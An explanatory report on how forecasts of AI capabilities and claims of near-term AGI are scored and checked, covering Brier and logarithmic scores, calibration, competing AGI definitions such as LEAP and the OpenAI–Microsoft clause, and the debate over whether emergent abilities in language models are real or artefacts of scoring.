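# Forecasts of new AI abilities and claims of near-term general intelligence: their track record and how to assess them

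## What is being forecast and how a forecast is scored

An AI forecast is a statement about what AI systems will be able to do and by when. Governments set policy and investors commit money based on these forecasts, so it matters how often they come true.

Some forecasts are about a particular ability, for example that the next AI model will be able to repair a large program or find a new proof. Others are about a number, for example that the best system will score above 90% on a named test by 31 December. The most far-reaching forecasts give a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Definitions of AGI vary, and the forecast dates vary with them. A forecast of a test score is the easiest to check, since anyone can look up the result. For a forecast of an ability, someone has to settle beforehand what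 counts as having it, including how often the system must succeed and which tools it may use.

An AGI forecast raises that difficulty for hundreds of abilities at once, and it is often unclear which stage the forecaster means. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes three stages: a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it; it comes into wide use; and it has a measurable effect on the economy or on security. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they may be forecasting different stages.

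Most numerical forecasts are about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. One of the best known, MMLU, tests knowledge in 57 subjects. In 2020 GPT-3 scored about 43% on it, against roughly 90% for human experts. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, and many other models then scored in the high 80s. The benchmark was by then saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the top systems, so a forecast of the next year's MMLU score would have been of little use.

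Five groups make most of the forecasts:

- Scaling researchers rely on scaling laws, fitted formulas that link a model's error to its size, its training data and its computing power; in such a formula, doubling an input cuts the error by a constant fraction.
- Superforecasters are people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions.
- Surveyed experts, usually AI researchers, fill in questionnaires about dates and probabilities.
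- Crowds forecast on websites such as Metaculus, which pools its users' probabilities, or on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as a probability.
- Company leaders predict in essays and interviews, often with knowledge of unreleased models, and usually with a large financial stake in the answer.

### Two forecasters and five questions

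A single outcome cannot show whether "80% likely" was a good forecast, because both outcomes are compatible with it. Evaluators therefore usually penalize each forecast for its distance from what happened and average the penalties over many questions. The most common penalty is the Brier score, which *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed for forecasts of rain. Its present form for yes/no questions is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

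Suppose that two invented forecasters, Nadia and Tom, answer five questions in January about the coming year.

| Will it happen this year? | Outcome | Nadia | Penalty | Tom | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top score on a maths benchmark passes 80% | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Top score on a coding benchmark passes 70% | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.01 |
| A model runs a shop at a profit for a month | No | 30% | 0.09 | 10% | 0.01 |
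| A free model matches last year's best paid one | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 90% | 0.01 |
| A model beats professional translators in a blind test | No | 60% | 0.36 | 90% | 0.81 |
| **Average (Brier score)** | | | **0.134** | | **0.170** |

Both forecasters were on the right side of 50% on four of the five questions and wrong on the one about translators. Tom was closer on the other four, but his overall score is worse because he lost more by being confident and wrong about the translators than he gained on the rest.

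Tom can't improve his score on average by stating something other than what he believes. If he believes the probability is q and states p, his expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². He can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when he states his real belief. Statisticians call a score with this property proper, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the mathematics. Some sensible-looking scores are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that awards the probability placed on the actual outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, a forecaster who honestly says 17% scores 0.72 on average under that rule, while one who falsely says 5% scores 0.80.

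The logarithmic score is also proper, but it penalizes confident misses much more heavily than the Brier score does. It is −ln(p), where p is here the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and lower is again better. Nadia averages 0.44 and Tom 0.54, while saying 50% every time would give 0.69. If Tom had said 99% about the translators instead of 90%, his Brier score would have risen only from 0.17 to 0.20, still better than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. His logarithmic score would have risen from 0.54 to 1.01, which is worse than the 0.69 for saying 50% every time. If he had said 100%, his Brier score would have been 0.21 and his logarithmic score infinite.

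Which score is preferable depends on the consequences of a mistake. Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, partly because it wants good forecasts of rare and consequential events, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters. The rival site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scores can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, no matter how much data there is. Conventions also differ. Brier's original version ran from 0 to 2, and some authors reverse the sign so that higher is better.

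### Calibration

Five questions are too few to show whether Tom is overconfident in general. That requires measuring his calibration, which is how closely the probabilities he states match how often the events happen. Suppose he then answers 100 questions, each time choosing from the same five probabilities.

| Tom's stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
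| 10% | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| 30% | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 70% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 90% | 20 | 15 | 75% |

Tom can tell likely events from unlikely ones, since the share of events that happened rises from row to row, but his probabilities are too extreme at both ends. A standard decomposition, derived in *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025), shows how each of these affects his Brier score of 0.234. Half of all the events happened, which gives a starting value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Sorting the events into groups that differ lowers the score by 0.029, and the gap between his stated probabilities and the actual shares raises it by 0.013. If he had said 25% wherever he said 10%, and corrected the other rows in the same way, he would have scored 0.221 without knowing anything more about AI. Real forecasters make the same mistake. In 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated,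 it rained only about half the time when the stated probability was 80% or more.

Good calibration alone, however, does not make a forecast useful. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about who is more likely to win. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. Her calibration is worse, because one in five of her 10% forecasts came true, but her forecast is more useful. The Brier score, for which lower is better, is consistent with this. Her score is 0.0085, and the first forecaster's is 0.0099.

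### Baselines

A score is meaningful only when compared with that of a baseline forecast, a simple rule that takes no insight to apply. The weakest such rule is to say 50% every time. Brier used one that is harder to beat, the long-run frequency of the event. In his example it rained on 3 occasions out of 10, so a forecaster with no skill who said 30% each time would score 0.21 on the modern scale, while the actual forecasts scored 0.095. A common way to summarize this comparison is the skill score, which *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, defines as the percentage improvement in Brier score over a naive baseline. Against a constant 50%, Nadia's skill score on her five questions is 46% and Tom's is 32%.

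That looks less impressive beside a better rule. Suppose that last year's rate of improvement, if it continued, would be enough for the two benchmark thresholds and the free model, and that nothing like the shop or the translation win had happened before. A rule that gives 80% to anything the trend would reach and 20% to anything that has never happened scores 0.04 and easily beats both of them. This kind of baseline is especially important for AI, because benchmark scores have risen so regularly that a forecaster can look well informed merely by expecting them to rise again. The test of skill is whether the forecaster knows something beyond the trend, and it can be hard to pass. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), a simple baseline predicted the dates of scientific advances better than any of the six AI models tested.

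Baselines also help keep easy questions from making forecasters look skilled. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 5% chance has an expected Brier score of 0.0475, compared with 0.25 for one who correctly gives an event a 50% chance. Anyone will therefore score well on a list of unlikely events ("Will a model win a Nobel Prize this year?"), and differences in Brier scores between tournaments mostly reflect differences in the questions. Metaculus avoids this problem with its Peer score, which compares each forecaster with everyone else on the same question.

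### What a short record can show

Suppose that every event has a 50% chance of happening, and that one forecaster correctly says 50% each time while another says 60%. Over five questions, the 60% forecaster gets the better Brier score whenever three or more events happen, which is half the time. More questions help, but slowly. MacKay calculates that a forecaster who is off by ten percentage points still has a 16% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions, and about a 2% chance over 400. This is because luck on a single question is about ten times as large as the penalty for the error, and its average effect shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. Similarly, in a simulation in Metaculus Journal's *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, 100 questions were enough to detect a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time.

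Those figures assume that the questions are independent, but questions about AI are not. A new training method or a jump in spending on computing power can raise scores in mathematics, coding and science in the same year, and then many cautious forecasts fail together. If five events each have an even chance and are independent, all five happen about 3% of the time. If all five depend entirely on whether AI progress is fast that year, they all happen half the time. When the results of n questions have an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent questions, so twenty questions with an average correlation of 0.3 carry about as much information as three independent ones.

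When many questions depend on the same event, gambling on that event can put a forecaster at the top of the ranking. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasting American politics in 2025 from September 2024, before the presidential election. An honest forecaster averages over both possible winners, while a gambler who treats one winner as certain has roughly an even chance of a very high score across the whole list. With enough entrants, the leader is likely to be a gambler who guessed right. A person who bet everything on one fast year for AI may have earned a reputation in the same way. Misses in the same direction over several separate years are better evidence of bias than many misses in one year. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports such a run from 2021 to 2024, when forecasters repeatedly expected progress to be slower than it was.

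Forecasters' errors can also be correlated, which weakens the case for trusting a crowd, because averaging removes mistakes only to the extent that people make different ones. Sarma and colleagues note that AI companies and forecasting communities share social networks and incentives. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) raises the concern that many people now privately consult the same AI system before settling on a number. Agreement between a survey, a market and a chief executive may therefore be much weaker evidence than agreement between three independent sources.

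The predictions that people remember are worse evidence than tournament results. Most past predictions about the arrival of AGI were informal and vague, and nobody kept a list of them. If a thousand commentators each pick a year at random from a span of twenty, about fifty will pick the right one, and journalists will want to interview those fifty. People also retell the embarrassing failures, but they forget the ordinary misses. Formal contests can also reward luck, though on a smaller scale. According to *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), the top three of 200 forecasters over ten questions may owe their places as much to luck as to skill.

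Counting only settled questions creates a less obvious bias. At the end of 2026, the answer to "Will a model do this before 2030?" can be yes or not yet, but it cannot be no. A tally of settled questions therefore contains too many successes and makes bold forecasters look better than they are. Metaculus deals with this by averaging each forecaster's score up to the scheduled closing date, with zeros for the days after an early yes. An outsider judging a pundit can do something similar by listing all of the pundit's predictions, including those still open, before looking at any outcomes.

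AGI can arrive at most once, so nobody can build up a record of predicting it, as Sarma and colleagues observe, and good calibration on short-term, precisely worded questions may not carry over to a distant and loosely defined one.

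## How to state a claim of general intelligence so that it can be checked

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until the forecaster says what would count as AGI. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Researchers have proposed many tests, from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, to the Wozniak coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, but none is generally accepted.

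A claim that AGI is near, or here, can be checked if it specifies a system, a range of tasks, a level of performance, a cost, a date and a judge. The system is easy to overlook. Within days of Brockman's remark, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said an unreleased, more capable model had generated the proof and Astra had then formalized and verified it. Outside mathematicians had not yet examined the proof when the AGI Society wrote. The proof is evidence about OpenAI's models as a group, but it does not show what Astra can do alone.

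The level of performance needs a success rate and a comparison group, because a typical adult, a median professional and the best person in the world are very different standards. Cost matters because a system that uses $10,000 of computing to do an hour's bookkeeping has the ability but will not replace any bookkeepers. The date has to refer to a particular event, such as the system first working in a laboratory or going on sale. The judge decides, from stated evidence, whether the claim came true.

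### What the main definitions require

OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and about full automation of labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives a more detailed version from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey. Metaculus has a "weak" and a "strong" AGI question. Google DeepMind has proposed a scale called Levels of AGI, and *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scoring system. The AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage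 drew up ten tasks for a bet on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027.

| Definition | Tasks | Level | Cost limit | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | None | None |
| HLMI | Every task | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | None |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | None |
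| LEAP | At least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Five times human labour | Majority of the panel |
| Metaculus, weak | Four named tests | Set for each test | None | Metaculus |
| Metaculus, strong | Four harder tests, one with a robot | Set for each test | None | Metaculus |
| Levels of AGI | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Five levels, from unskilled person to better than everyone | None | None |
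| *A Definition of AGI* | Ten cognitive domains | Well-educated adult | None | Test scores |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten named tasks | Set for each task | None | A panel of judges |

The charter leaves open how to measure "most". It could mean most jobs, most hours worked or most of the total value of work as measured by wages. The definition also covers "systems", plural, so a collection of separate programs for bookkeeping, driving, radiology and other work could meet it even if none of them could do another's job. A single system that was as good as an ordinary person at everything would not meet it, because the definition requires outperforming humans.

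HLMI and full automation are harder to reach because HLMI covers every task and full automation covers every occupation. A system that did everything better than people but couldn't repair old plumbing cheaply would fail, although almost everyone would call it general. Thousands of specialised machines could in principle succeed. Both definitions also concern feasibility, not adoption. Full automation requires only that machines "could be built" for any occupation, so a judge might have to rule on machines that nobody has made. The term HLMI is also ambiguous, since Sarma and colleagues use an older survey's wording, under which it means doing most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

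LEAP's version compares systems with professionals as of 2025, so the bar won't rise as professionals improve by using AI tools. It omits physical work and requires the system to be commercially available, so an unreleased model cannot meet it. The 10% of tasks that a system may fail could be the ones employers mostly pay for, such as deciding whether a reactor is safe to restart. A system trained on each occupation in turn could meet the definition even if it could not learn a new one. Excelling in every occupation but one would not be enough. In a footnote, the Forecasting Research Institute gives a second wording, "outperforms the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which raises the level from the 90th percentile to the very best and drops the cost limit.

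Metaculus avoids vague words by naming tests. Its weak question requires a single system to pass a Turing test, solve puzzles about which noun a pronoun refers to, do well on the maths section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam) and explore the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Its strong question requires a system to pass a longer Turing test, average 90% on MMLU, score highly on programming problems and assemble a model car with a robot. Named tests are easy to check, but developers can train for them, so a system could pass all four weak tests and be of little use for anything else. A system that ran a company well would still fail both sets of tests if it admitted to being an AI in the Turing test, and it would fail the strong set if it could not control a robot.

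DeepMind's Levels of AGI measures generality and performance separately. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. The lowest level requires only the performance of an unskilled person, and DeepMind's researchers placed ChatGPT there in 2023, so a claim of "AGI" on this scale means little unless it gives the level. The scale also has no fixed list of tasks, so two evaluators could give different levels to a system that is expert at nearly everything but hopeless at a few things. A later cognitive framework from DeepMind compares systems with people in one mental faculty at a time, such as learning or attention. This gives a profile of strengths and weaknesses, but a system with a good profile may still be unable to hold down a job.

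Some researchers would accept the low bar. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need the entire internet and would learn from far less than people do. Most definitions in the table set no limit on training data, so a system could satisfy them and still fail Bach's standard.

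*A Definition of AGI* scores models on ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, each worth 10%. It takes the domains from a well-established psychological theory of human intelligence and adapts the tests that psychologists give to people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory storage as a severe weakness. A total can hide such a gap. A model that was perfect in nine domains but remembered nothing from one day to the next would score 90% but struggle in most jobs. A deaf scholar would fall short of 100%, although everyone would call them generally intelligent. The score also does not account for cost.

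Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. According to the AGI Society, they treat success on eight as strong evidence that a system is general. Three of the tasks call for Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries. Reaching eight requires at least one of these, so almost every person would fail. The list has no physical work and little ordinary office work, so a system could pass without being able to run a payroll. If different systems may do different tasks, a set of specialised programs could also pass.

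Other definitions are based on AI's effects. In one version that Sarma and colleagues describe, transformative AI is AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A narrow system that designed drugs and materials might qualify, but a fully human-level system that regulators kept off the market would not.

### How far wording moves the date

In Grace and colleagues' October 2023 survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. The 69-year gap is odd, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

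Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they point to differences in how they asked the questions. They told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the HLMI question. Before the question on full automation, they asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had respondents think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of such an occupation may well choose a later date.

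The answers depended on how the question was asked, even when the definition of HLMI stayed the same. Half of the respondents gave the probability of HLMI within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The first group put the 50% point 34 years away, in about 2057, and the second put it 17 years away, in about 2040. The published estimate of 2047 combines the two groups.

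Some gaps between forecast dates are reasonable because one question is plainly harder than the other. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Metaculus forecasters expected weak AGI, as Metaculus defines it, in February 2028 and the more demanding strong AGI in July 2033. But when two sources word their questions differently, the difference between their dates may have nothing to do with their views of AI. Comparing answers to an identically worded question over time is safer, since the effect of the wording should then be roughly constant.

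### The LEAP wording dispute

A summary can misstate the question a survey asked. LEAP's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025), described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one AI is a capable assistant, in the moderate one it is an effective collaborator, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people, writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days, weeks or months. The report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. But the survey had asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists" would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the general level of AI progress.

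The main text of the report on the LEAP survey of AI experts presented the results as the chance of rapid progress, while a footnote described them as the chance that the panel would choose "rapid". The survey had actually asked what share of panelists would choose it. Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the discrepancy, and the blogger titotal analysed it in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*.

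The probability of rapid progress and the expected share of votes for it differ even for an expert who reasons perfectly. To adapt titotal's example, suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 85% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens and 20% to do so if it doesn't. The expected share of votes is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. LEAP scores such answers by squared error, so the best answer is the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes, 35%. Under absolute error, the best answer would be the median, 20%. An expert who expected the same votes in each case but gave rapid progress only a 5% chance would answer 23%, the figure that the report published as a probability.

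Few panelists probably did this arithmetic. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly scenario descriptions, and the superforecaster David Mathers admitted misreading it. The 23% therefore probably mixes answers to different readings of the question, and nobody can now separate them.

The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that the rapid scenario is the closest match. It made the same change in its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. It defended asking about the panel's votes, which can be counted, because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a question about the scenarios themselves would then be impossible to score. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, gave the example of a stubborn panelist who will call any future "rapid", and whose prediction of his colleagues' votes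 is more useful than his own opinion. Karger added that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence.

titotal agreed that a flaw in one question out of 18 did not undo the rest, but replied that a single number cannot separate a belief about AI from a belief about the panel. An answer of 50% could come from someone who trusts the panel and is unsure about AI, or from someone who thinks that the panel will vote at random. titotal would ask for the probability of each scenario, then for the chance that each will be the panel's most common choice, and then for the share of the panel that would recognise rapid progress if it happened. Nobody can score the answers about the scenarios themselves, but they are the beliefs that most readers want to know.

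Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. It includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, and there is no slower option. Because the question asks for the best match, a future with less progress would still count as slow, so a high figure for "slow" does not mean that the experts expect those robots.

### Letting a panel decide

LEAP's AGI question also depends on a vote. Panelists give the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. A vote can settle the question when no measurement can, but forecasters must then predict how future experts will interpret the definition. For the scenario question, Murphy and colleagues plan to poll the panel in December 2030, or to recruit a new one with the same mix of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists if the original is no longer available.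 Even with the same mix of professions, the experts' standards could still change. Musser recounts that AI researchers used to change where they drew the line between human and machine after every advance.

Votes on narrower questions are more dependable. LEAP also asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. For the answer to be yes, the institute that awards the prizes must first report a solution. If a person found it with AI's help, a majority of five specialists must then agree that the AI-assisted part was original and important and probably could not have been produced without the AI. The specialists have much less room to disagree when they judge one piece of work by a stated criterion than when they judge whether AGI exists.

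### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For years, a large contract between Microsoft and OpenAI depended on the meaning of AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI wrote of licensing its "pre-AGI technologies". Under the partnership, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, but the definition in OpenAI's charter was too loose to determine when that had happened. According to Willison, The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had agreed on a financial test the year before. Under this test, AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

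Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, although judging how much a system can generate is still partly prediction. Profit is also a poor proxy for general intelligence. A very successful advertising system could pass a profit test without being general, and a fully general system could fail it if competitors copied the system and drove the price down. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

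That arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft's licence, no longer exclusive, would run through 2032. Quartz (2026) reported that Microsoft therefore no longer has to assess whether OpenAI has reached AGI, and Willison concludes that the clause is dead. The two companies, with billions of dollars at stake, had tried a profit figure and then a panel before settling on fixed dates.

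### A checklist for one sentence

Suppose someone says in December 2026, "AGI is two years away." Answering the questions below turns this claim into a forecast, and the right-hand column gives one possible set of answers.

| Detail | What to ask | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| System | One model or several? On sale or internal? | One system on public sale, with the same tools for every task |
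| Tasks | Which tasks, and who picks them? | 500 unpublished tasks, drawn at random from 50 desk jobs |
| Level | Compared with whom, and how often? | Blind graders rate its work at least as good as a median professional's on 90% of the tasks |
| Cost | How much may it spend? | No more than the professional's pay for the same task |
| Date | By when, exactly? | 31 December 2028 |
| Judge | Who decides, and on what evidence? | A named testing organisation with no financial ties to the developer, which publishes its results |

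The speaker also has to give a probability, since "two years away" could mean 50% or 95%, which would receive very different Brier scores. These answers leave out physical work and the ability to learn a new job over several months. A listener who considers either essential to general intelligence can add it to the task row and ask the speaker for a new date.

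## How to tell whether an ability really appeared suddenly

Sometimes every small model fails at a task and then a larger one succeeds. If this happens often, trends are a poor guide to new abilities, because the small models' failures don't show when a larger model will succeed. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. On a graph of performance against scale, the line stays near the score for random guessing and then climbs well above it. They argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

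They plotted eight tasks across five families of language models. The models in a family share a design but differ in size, which researchers usually give as the number of parameters, the values that a model adjusts during training. The graphs in fact used training compute, the total number of calculations in training, but the two mostly rise together. Four of the jumps looked like this:

| Task | Family | Largest size near chance | First size clearly above chance | Increase |
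|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 2 times |
| MMLU exam questions | Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 7.1 billion | 70 billion | 10 times |
| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher (DeepMind) | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 39 times |
| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM (Google) | 62 billion | 540 billion | 9 times |

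GPT-3's failure on the Word in Context benchmark had already misled experts. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed a different design. PaLM later succeeded with the same basic design and about eight times GPT-3's training compute.

The size at which an ability appears also varies between model families. On 14 tasks, PaLM (62 billion parameters) scored above chance, while the larger GPT-3 (175 billion) and Google's LaMDA (137 billion) did not. Wei and colleagues thought better training data might be one reason.

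### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. For example, an answer to a ten-step task might count only if every step is right. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong steps |
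|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

As a model's accuracy on each step of a task rises from 0.5 to 0.99, it makes steadily fewer mistakes. But someone who counts only perfect answers will see almost no improvement at first and then a sudden jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues connected this to scaling laws. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and its loss measures how little probability it gave to the right ones. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, as (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative. The chance of getting one token right is then exp(−(N/c)^α), and the chance of getting L tokens right is that number to the power L. The longer the answer, the larger the model size at which accuracy rises. The formula assumes errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false,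 but its curves look much like the published ones.

A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model with a 0.001 chance of answering each question perfectly will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, the same score as a model with no ability. On a 10,000-question test, it would get about ten right.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of score can make steady improvement look sudden. It used four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy on longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When the same outputs were rescored by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or change to correct an answer, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance. Accuracy also fell roughly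 geometrically as answers got longer, as expected when every token must be right. This last result is the most persuasive, because choosing a more lenient score would not have produced it.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks that supplied many of Wei and colleagues' examples. More than 92% of the reported jumps occurred under two scores. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model's top choice is right. Both scores are common, so the percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses them. For LaMDA, whose outputs were public, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice score with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

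Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. Small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs improved smoothly with size when judged by their average error. When the researchers counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the same networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. They produced a similar jump with handwritten characters by giving a network credit only if it classified a whole set correctly. These experiments prove that the scoring method can produce a jump, but not that it produced any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that some reported emergent abilities were not real, but they did not deny that language models can have such abilities.

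### Jumps that a smoother score does not remove

Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 paper, replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is no use even though it is close. The same goes for most forecasts of abilities, since an employer wants to know when a model will finish a job correctly. Wei agreed that a smoother score would be very valuable if it could predict when models will start giving perfect answers, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

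He also accepted that the line would probably look smooth if developers trained models of every possible size, since one extra parameter can hardly transform a model. But the line would still have a flat stretch, and extending that stretch would still give the wrong forecast.

Some jumps remain when researchers change the score. When Wei and colleagues measured loss on a task that involves converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the curve still had a sharp bend. On three tasks they tried scores that give partial credit, and performance still jumped at the same model size. The second result is weaker evidence, because two of the partial-credit scores, BLEU and ROUGE, can themselves change abruptly. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, both fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly.

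*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) provides more systematic evidence. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and compared them by their loss on the training text instead of their size. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 sets of test questions, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

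Du and colleagues also tried smoother scores on the two sets of exam questions. The probability that the models assigned to the right option began to rise at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score improved earlier, but it was no better than guessing until the models reached the threshold. If the Brier score is calculated by adding up the squared errors for all the options, a model that gives each of four options 25% scores 0.75. A model that is confidently wrong scores higher, which is worse, so it can improve by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. A smooth Brier curve, like the one Schaeffer and colleagues found for LaMDA, is therefore not enough to show that the ability itself grew gradually.

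The 2.2 threshold applies only to models trained on the same mix of text, divided into tokens in the same way. It is also of limited use for forecasting, because Du and colleagues could find it only after some of their models had crossed it.

### Differences between training runs

Most graphs of emergence show one model at each size. But results can differ greatly with the random seed, a number that determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models of each size, differing only in their seeds, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add the 40-digit numbers and one that mostly could not.

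The group of successful models appeared abruptly once models had a minimum number of layers or attention heads (the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on). Above that minimum, the share of successful models rose gradually with size. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created them.

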